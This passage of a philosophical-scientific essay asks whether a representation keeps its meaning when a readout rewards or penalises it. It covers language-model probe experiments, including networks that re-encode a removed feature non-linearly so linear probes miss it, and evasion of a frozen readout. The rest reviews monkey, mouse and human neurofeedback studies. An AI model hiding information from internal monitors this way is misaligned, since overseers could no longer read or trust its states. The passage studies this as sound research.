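In every model tested in *Represented but misread*, linear probes could tell whether statements containing a negation were true, with accuracy at or near the maximum. Several of the models still answered poorly when asked whether the statements were true, until later training improved their answers. Probes also separated human-written from AI-written text well, but the models' answers often ranked the two in reverse, and later training on average made the answers worse. A fresh probe with an AUROC of 0.86 therefore doesn't show whether later layers use the information properly, ignore it or use it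 backwards.

Fel and colleagues provide better evidence of use in a small artificial network, because they compared its accuracy with the best it could achieve without a particular feature. The best possible accuracy on the task was 0.806 with the feature and 0.652 without it. At regular intervals during training, they found the directions in which activations varied with the feature and removed them. When they did this every 20 steps or less often, the network rebuilt a linear version of the feature between removals. With removals every 10 steps or more often, linear probes found almost no trace of the feature, but the network still reached an accuracy of 0.80 immediately after a new removal, so its later layers must have been using the feature.

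The network had encoded the feature in its combinations with other features. For example, suppose the forbidden feature $x$ and an ordinary feature $c$ are each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The network stores $c$ and the product $xc$.

| $x$ | $c$ | Stored product $xc$ |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 |

The stored product and $c$ both average zero whether $x$ is +1 or −1, so any weighted sum of them has the same average for both values of $x$. A linear readout therefore cannot recover the feature, but a later layer that can multiply the product by $c$ gets $x$ exactly. The code in the experiment was only approximately a product, and a non-linear probe could read it almost perfectly.

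Fel and colleagues found something similar in an image classifier when they removed linear information about the background of pictures at a middle layer. Linear probes at that layer fell close to chance, but a non-linear probe still had an AUROC above 0.98, and linear probes worked again within two layers. These experiments removed information outright instead of rewarding a low score, and the artificial network was trained only once, but they still lend some support to Nanda's worry about frequent refitting. The harmfulness runs showed little sign of such a non-linear code, because non-linear probes improved on fresh linear ones by only 0.02 to 0.04, and by similar amounts in networks trained without a harmfulness penalty.

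In Xun's experiments, probes read a direction easily, but pushing along it had almost no effect. In the artificial network, by contrast, later layers use a state that a linear readout cannot read. If the later layers determine what the state means, it can still represent the forbidden feature, and the linear readout's failure is no evidence that the network has stopped representing it.

The natural next test for the trained language models is to steer along both the original direction and the fresh one. Suppose that pushing along the original direction made a model more cautious before training, but only pushing along the fresh direction does so afterwards. The later layers would then be reading the information from its new place, as the correction does in the shifted state. If neither push has any effect, the fresh probe has probably found information that the later layers don't use, although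 a null result at one layer would not prove this. If the original direction still steers the output after the readout along it has lost its accuracy, the later layers are responding to a position that no longer reliably indicates harm, and on a consumer-based view the network misrepresents the text.

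## What happens in brains when an outside decoder rewards neural activity

Neuroscientists rewarded brain activity through outside decoders decades before anyone trained a language model on a probe's score. In these experiments, a decoder turns signals from electrodes or a scanner into a number, and the subject earns a reward when the number reaches a target or rises. The same activity still reaches the cells that normally use it, such as those that drive muscles or those in later visual areas. A decoder's success does not show what those cells depend on, so the relevant result here is what happened to the activity's original role once it also earned rewards.

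### Rewarding single neurons

Operant conditioning makes a behaviour more frequent by rewarding it. Fetz (1969), in *Operant conditioning of cortical unit activity*, applied it to single neurons in awake macaques. The monkeys received a food pellet when a chosen neuron in the precentral cortex, which helps to control movement, fired at a high rate. After several training sessions, they could raise a newly found neuron's firing rate by 50% to 500%.

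The monkeys could usually see or hear how fast the neuron was firing. In one version, the arm of a lit meter moved to the right as the rate rose, and the feeder released food when the arm reached a certain point. According to *A Learning Theory for Reward-Modulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity with Application to Biofeedback* (2008), monkeys learned within a few minutes to raise the rate, or to lower it when low rates earned the food. The rates of neighbouring neurons tended to change in the same direction. But monkeys could also learn to raise the rate of one neuron and lower that of another only a few tenths of a millimetre away.

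A monkey may earn the pellet most easily by making whatever movement normally accompanies the neuron's firing. The neuron would then keep its old role, and the food would only make that movement more common. Fetz and Finocchio (1971), in *Operant Conditioning of Specific Patterns of Neural and Muscular Activity*, examined how closely firing is linked to movement. They held a monkey's arm in a cast, recorded a cortical cell and four arm muscles, and rewarded different combinations of activity. The cell was active together with particular muscles under several conditions, but rewarding bursts from the cell while the muscles stayed quiet could break this link.

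A broken correlation does not by itself show that the meaning has changed. In Millikan's terms, a burst in this region is at least partly an instruction, and an instruction can go unfulfilled because other neurons cancel it. The burst had gained a second role, earning food. The experiment does not settle whether its role for the muscles had changed or other signals were overriding it, so it does not favour any of the four views.

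### Learning a new decoder

A brain-computer interface lets an animal or a person control a device through recorded brain activity. In *Neural constraints on learning*, Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014) recorded 85 to 91 signals, one per electrode, from the motor cortex of two rhesus monkeys. A decoder turned the signals into the velocity of a cursor. The monkeys had to move the cursor to one of eight targets, and they hardly moved their hands while doing so.

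The signals tended to rise and fall together, and ten dimensions captured most of this shared variation. In each session, Sadtler and colleagues replaced the decoder. Some new decoders used the same ten dimensions but linked the familiar patterns to different cursor movements. Others required the neurons to vary together in new ways.

To see the difference, suppose two neurons always fire at the same rate as each other, either 10 or 20 times a second. A decoder that adds the rates gets 20 or 40, and moves the cursor left for 20 and right for 40. If researchers reverse this rule, the monkey can recover by firing both neurons at the higher rate when it wants to go left. But if the new decoder subtracts one rate from the other, it always gets 0, and the monkey can move the cursor only by making the neurons fire at different rates.

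The monkeys regained good control in the 42 sessions with the first kind of change, usually within a few hundred attempts. In the 54 sessions with the second kind, they learned little or nothing. Both kinds impaired control equally at first, so a harder start does not explain the difference.

The same laboratory later compared the patterns that three monkeys produced before and after learning, in 48 experiments with learnable decoders. The monkeys kept nearly the same set of patterns but produced them for different intended movements, although the best strategy would have been to develop new patterns that moved the cursor faster. A pattern that had served for aiming left might now serve for aiming up. Their control stayed worse than with the original decoder, by about as much as would be expected if their set of patterns were fixed. They might have developed new patterns if they had tried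 harder.

The reused patterns took on a new role for the decoder. This is the reverse of the shifted state, because the reader changed first and the producer adapted to it. But the decoder was more than a source of reward, because the monkey used it to move the cursor, much as it uses muscles to move an arm. An accurate reading helped the monkey reach the target. The decoder was therefore more like the classifier through which Harding's network gives its answer than like a reward readout. If the system includes the decoder, the result supports the first view, that meaning depends on the user through which a system acts. The result provides little evidence about what the patterns did for the rest of the brain, since the arm stayed still.

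### One pattern for two decoders

*Learning leaves a memory trace in motor cortex* (Losey, Hennig et al., 2024) tested whether neural activity can suit two decoders at once. Three monkeys used a familiar decoder, learned a new one, and then went back to the familiar one. The 43 sessions, with eight targets each, gave 344 comparisons between activity before and after learning. The researchers calculated how the new decoder would have moved the cursor if it had still been connected.

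In 218 of the 344 comparisons, the later activity would have moved the cursor towards the target faster than the earlier activity. Almost all of this gain came from changes that the familiar decoder ignores, and the gain was at least as large where the monkeys controlled the cursor best. The third monkey, which generally learned less than the other two, showed no reliable gain on average.

This shows that activity can serve two readers without a compromise between them, as the separate-meaning view requires. But both decoders would have moved the cursor to the same target, so their contents agree, whereas the readers in the painter's case need different things. The monkeys also had many dimensions of neural activity to work with. Activity can meet two readers' different needs if they depend on different directions, but not if both depend on the same one. The new decoder was also disconnected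 at the time, so, like a reward readout after training, it counts as a reader only on theories that let past use determine a state's function.

These changes took hours. *De Novo Brain-Computer Interfacing Deforms Manifold of Populational Neural Activity Patterns* (Iwama, Zhang and Ushiba, 2022) reports that the range of patterns itself changed when people learned from scratch to control an interface through scalp electrodes. In *Stability of motor representations after paralysis* (2022), by contrast, a paralysed woman used an interface for weeks, and the way her brain activity distinguished her fingers hardly changed. She did not learn to separate the fingers that the decoder confused. However, the researchers never altered her decoder to force her to adapt, and she saw only whether each attempt had worked.

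### Rewarded patterns in visual cortex

Decoded neurofeedback rewards people for a pattern of brain activity without telling them what the pattern stands for. Shibata, Watanabe and colleagues used it on ten people in *Perceptual Learning Incepted by Decoded fMRI Neurofeedback Without Stimulus Presentation* (2011). They showed each person striped patches at three orientations and fitted a decoder to scans of V1 and V2, the earliest visual areas of the cortex. They then picked one orientation at random as each person's target.

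For the next five or ten days, participants lay in the scanner without seeing any stripes and tried to "somehow regulate activity in the posterior part of the brain" to enlarge a green disc. The disc's size showed the probability the decoder assigned to the target orientation based on their brain activity, and a larger average size earned a larger bonus. They learned to enlarge the disc on the first day. Afterwards, nobody's explanation of what the disc meant was close to correct, and their guesses about the target orientation were no better than chance.

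They nevertheless became better at recognising the target orientation in visual noise, but not the other two. People who had produced more of the target pattern in total improved more, with a correlation of 0.87. Six other people, who took the tests without the training, did not improve.

People got better at seeing stripes, which suggests that the parts of the brain that judge orientation went on using this activity as they had before. If the reward had changed the pattern's meaning to something like "larger disc", there would be no reason to expect this improvement. The pattern kept its old role and also came to affect how much people were paid. This favours the view that the parts of the brain that use a pattern determine its meaning. Neander's theory fits the result about as well, because the early visual areas still had the function of responding to orientation.

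The improvement is also the best evidence that participants had not simply raised the decoder's output with brain activity unrelated to seeing stripes. Many such patterns could raise it, because the decoder computes weighted sums of brain signals. But the improvement was measured in only ten people and was clear at only one of four noise levels. Shibata, Sasaki and colleagues also replied to a published comment on the study.

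If the pattern means "stripes at this angle", as the first view holds, every successful attempt on the training days produced a false state, since there were no stripes to see. That is odd, but Papineau could accept it, as he accepts false eagle calls. The participants' chance-level guesses, however, suggest that they did not experience the orientation. Most of the induced activity may have had no effect on later areas, or it may have resembled the normal pattern only in the features the decoder measured.

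Other studies with this method found effects specific to what the decoder had learned to detect. In *Multivoxel neurofeedback selectively modulates confidence without changing perceptual performance* (2016), people earned rewards for patterns associated with high or low confidence. Their confidence in their judgements changed, but their accuracy did not. When asked how they had enlarged the disc, they gave answers such as counting or thinking about food. *Differential Activation Patterns in the Same Brain Region* (Shibata, Watanabe and colleagues, 2016) reports that rewarding different patterns in one region led to opposite emotional states. Some of the researchers hold patents on the method.

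More direct evidence that neurons can keep an old role comes from mice. Jeon, Fuchs and colleagues (2022), in *Existing function in primary visual cortex is not perturbed*, rewarded mice for producing selected activity patterns in the primary visual cortex and followed the same neurons over time. The neurons' activity changed a good deal during the task, but outside it they responded to images as they had before.

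The same neurons had one role when the mouse was looking at images and another when it was working for a reward. This fits the separate-meaning view, if the decoder counts as a reader, and it fits Harding's practice of assessing representation one task at a time. The result is less helpful for understanding a single activation that two readers use at the same time, as when a language model's readout scores the text the model is writing.

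### Patterns that exist because of the reward

*Evidence for a neural law of effect* (Athalye, Santos et al., 2018) came closest to isolating the effect of reward. The researchers chose two groups of two to four neurons in the motor cortex of each of ten mice. When the first group became more active and the second less active, a laser stimulated the mouse's dopamine cells, which normally fire in bursts when a reward is better than expected. The opposite pattern was equally common at the start but produced only a tone. Six control mice had the same surgery and laser light, but their dopamine cells did not respond to the light.

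Over four daily sessions, the ten mice produced the rewarded pattern increasingly often, while the controls did not. Five of them learned to clearly prefer it over the opposite pattern. In those five, the chosen neurons increasingly varied together in the way the decoder measured. Other neurons recorded at the same time did not start varying together more. No visible movement became more frequent, though Athalye and colleagues cannot rule out very subtle movements.

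Here the decoder and the reward explain why the pattern became common, and on Garson's theory the pattern has the function of setting off the stimulation. This is the strongest support in these experiments for the view that the reward readout matters, but it supports a claim about function more than one about content. The decoder did not use the pattern as evidence of anything else, so, like the breeder who wants loud barks, it was a selector but not a consumer. For the mouse, producing the pattern was like pressing a lever, an act that is neither true nor false. The experiment also did not test how the rest of the brain had used the neurons' activity beforehand, so it cannot show whether that activity lost an earlier role.

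### Limits of the comparison

None of these decoders penalised activity that the subject's own brain needed for the task. Some of the monkeys earned food for lower firing rates, but no other task required them to keep those rates high. These experiments therefore lacked the pressure that led language models to evade a frozen readout. Researchers could run a closer test by showing people striped patches and paying them both for judging the orientation correctly and for keeping the decoder's score for it low. If people managed both, and a newly fitted decoder could still recover the orientation, their visual cortex would be in something like the shifted state.

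The animal also receives the reward and can change its strategy to get more, whereas a language model receives nothing it could enjoy or seek out. Athalye's mice are a partial exception because the laser acted directly on their dopamine cells, but they too could hear how close they were to the target.

The meter, the cursor, the disc and the tones also give subjects feedback on what the decoder is reading. *Coexistence of Reward and Unsupervised Learning During the Operant Conditioning* (2014) notes that monkeys raised the firing of single neurons when they had immediate feedback on it. The brain can use the decoder's output to correct its next attempt, whereas a language model does not normally receive a readout's score as input.

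Brains also learn by different rules than language models do. The 2008 model of Fetz's experiments changes the connections between neurons according to the timing of their spikes and a reward signal. This rule doesn't need the decoder's derivative, so the brain experiments are most like training that uses a readout's score only as a number. Under that kind of training, language models' directions also kept most of their old relation to harm. The brain experiments offer little guidance about training that passes a loss back through the readout.

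*Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* (2026) simulates learning with decoders outside the natural range of patterns. Recovery was worse when the decoder stopped tracking how the activity was changing, even if it could still adjust its weights. This tracking is roughly similar to refitting a reward readout, but tracking helps the network do its task, whereas refitting keeps a penalty in force.
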